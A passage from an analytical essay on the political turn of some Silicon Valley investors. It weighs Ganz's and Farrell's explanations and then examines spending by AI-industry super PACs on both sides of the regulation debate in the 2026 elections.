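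Ganz takes as his model Musk's purchase of Twitter, after which Musk dismissed much of the staff and took control of what users saw. Before the Department of Government Efficiency began work, Ganz correctly predicted that it would treat the civil service the same way. His theory also helps explain why these investors tolerated Trump's restrictions on immigration. An investor who expects AI to do engineers' work may not care about the extra visas wanted by an employer who needs thousands of engineers.

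Class interest is too broad to explain who changed party, because Hoffman and Moskovitz belong to the same class as Andreessen and Musk. Ganz accepts that only a fraction of the industry defected and that American capitalists as a whole are badly organised. He says the defectors see themselves as a futurist avant-garde, ahead even of the rest of Silicon Valley. If so, their vision of the future sets them apart, rather than their class. The 2017 founder survey fits only part of his theory. Most founders wanted weaker unions, but most also wanted higher taxes on the wealthy, and three-quarters had supported Clinton.

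### When a business model becomes a philosophy

Most of these explanations treat belief and interest as rivals. Farrell thinks that the two support each other. In his 2024 essay for American Affairs, he argues that some investors have mistaken a business model for a political philosophy. His account goes roughly like this:

1. A founder succeeds by ignoring old rules and replacing an established company.
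2. She concludes that new organisations should replace old ones everywhere, including in government.
3. Her friends made their money in the same way, so they agree with her, and younger founders admire her for saying it.
4. When a regulator or journalist gets in her way, she sees an enemy of progress instead of someone with a different view.
5. She invests in companies and politicians that fit this philosophy, which gives her more money and pride to lose if it is wrong.

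She never has to lie. Farrell calls this "the ordinary workings of human minds" and denies that it is hypocrisy. He thinks the idealism in the cryptocurrency and AI industries is real and makes the problem worse, because people examine their ideals less critically than their schemes.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that humans evolved to reason mainly so that they could justify themselves and persuade others. People are therefore good at finding reasons for what they already want to believe, and much better at spotting flaws in other people's arguments than in their own. Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and others in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved logical problems and explained their answers. The experimenters later showed them one of their own explanations as if another person had written it. More than half of those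 who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument.

On this theory, people correct their mistakes by arguing with others who disagree. A venture capitalist whose partners, friends and podcast guests all own cryptocurrency seldom has to argue with anyone who disagrees. Farrell compares this to the rule, named after the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, that anyone can design a security system so clever that they cannot break it themselves.

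Ross Ulbricht, the founder of Silk Road, is Farrell's most extreme example. Not long after predicting that such markets would stay free of violence, he tried to pay for the murder of a seller who had threatened to publish other sellers' names and addresses. Probably nobody died, because the supposed killers appear to have been swindlers and an undercover agent. Farrell suspects that Ulbricht never saw the contradiction. His case is poor evidence about investors in general. Andreessen is a milder case, since his complaints about the largest companies and about their takeovers conflict, and venture capitalists have a financial interest in both.

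Farrell did not invent his theory to explain the endorsements of Trump. He notes in *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* that the essay had come back from its final edits before Andreessen and Horowitz announced their choice. But a theory that combines sincerity with self-interest can explain almost any statement by a rich person. These observations would count against it:

- Investors sell their cryptocurrency and still defend the same philosophy years later, when it no longer helps them.
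- Private messages show that they never believed it.
- Investors who often debate their critics are just as one-sided as those who avoid them.
- People with the same business model reach opposite political conclusions.

Some evidence of the last kind already exists. Hoffman invested in start-ups, including OpenAI, and became one of the largest Democratic donors. Farrell can reply that he is describing one faction of Silicon Valley, but he then needs to explain why investors in the same business came to support different parties.

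An investor's belief can also come before his financial interest. According to Morozov, Thiel compared ESG, the practice of rating companies on their environmental and social conduct, to Chinese communism, and then financed an investment fund that opposed ESG. The fund gave him a financial reason to want others to share his opinion, but it was a small part of his fortune, so it was probably not why he held that opinion.

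### The AI super PACs

In the 2026 elections, AI companies and investors financed opposite sides of the argument over regulation. These donations are better evidence of what donors wanted than those of 2024, when a gift to Trump could have been about taxes, immigration or cryptocurrency.

Fairshake, a cryptocurrency political committee, gave the donors a model. It raised a very large sum and spent it against a few legislators who wanted strict rules. This approach can influence many other legislators, provided they believe they could be next. Karpf (2024) recounts that in 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democrats, in their primaries. The technology writer Molly White, who tracked the spending, observed that in such races the cryptocurrency committees cared more about removing a critic than about who replaced them. This fits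 the promise in the "Little Tech Agenda" to disregard party.

Andreessen Horowitz was the largest known donor of the 2026 cycle by May, ahead of George Soros ($102.9 million) and Musk ($85 million), according to the Latin Times. Musk had said in 2025 that he would give less to politics, but Fortune (2026) reported that he was donating to Republicans again.

Two networks of super PACs concentrated on AI:

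| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive ($1 million), among others |
| Policy | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Candidates | Both parties | Both parties |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit group associated with Public First, on condition that the group did not spend the money on elections. Such a condition has limited force. If the group had planned to spend $5 million of its own on policy advertisements, it could pay for them with Anthropic's money and spend the $5 million on something else.

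The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports slightly higher spending on his race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First in his favour.

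Bores came second in June, although his supporters' network outspent his opponents' by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore punished the author of a law it disliked, but did not get a candidate who disagreed with him. Other legislators could learn from the race that writing an AI law may bring both an $8 million campaign against them and $15 million in support.

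State elections also attracted money, since states had passed most of the AI laws. Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that AI committees had raised $107 million by August and spent $55.5 million on federal races. They then became more cautious. Many voters were angry about new data centres and the threat to jobs, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. A committee that supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning can expect about 39 of them to win even if its spending changes no results, but it may still gain the winners' goodwill.

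Leading the Future's most expensive effort in a competitive race failed. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it had started with. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

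Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's own, so the results reflect Republicans' poor performance more than voters' opinions of AI safety laws. This weakens Public First's claim that the results were a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The votes on data centres are better evidence of public anger, although someone may oppose a noisy data centre near her home without having an opinion on how AI companies should test their models.

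### What the division means for the three accounts

An industry-wide belief in light regulation cannot explain two networks with opposite aims. The libertarian account can still be true of particular people, but it only partly fits even Leading the Future, whose donors wanted a national set of rules and whose two largest investors had supported a president who favours tariffs.

The opportunistic account explains Andreessen and Horowitz best. They own shares in many young cryptocurrency and AI companies, and most of their donations went to committees that dealt with those industries. It explains OpenAI and Anthropic less well. The two companies sell similar products under the same state laws, so a safety rule should cost them roughly the same, yet Brockman and Amodei paid for opposite campaigns. Anthropic's reputation for caution may explain some of the difference. Brockman's donations also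 did not simply follow his company's policy, since OpenAI was asking California for a stronger law in the same months.

Farrell's account fits both networks. Investors who own dozens of start-ups think rules endanger progress, and a company that markets itself as careful thinks careful companies need the law's support. Each side may be sincere. The theory would face a harder test if Anthropic fell behind its competitors and could recover only by releasing models faster. If Amodei still kept spending money to support stricter laws, his beliefs would no longer match his business interests.

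The elections provide little support for the technocratic account, because both networks tried to influence legislators rather than take over their work. The account also does not predict which party someone will choose. Karp wants engineers to help the state fight wars and catch criminals, which Trump's supporters in the industry wanted too. But he was still a Democrat in 2024, although he told the Financial Times that he disliked the party's direction and might reconsider.
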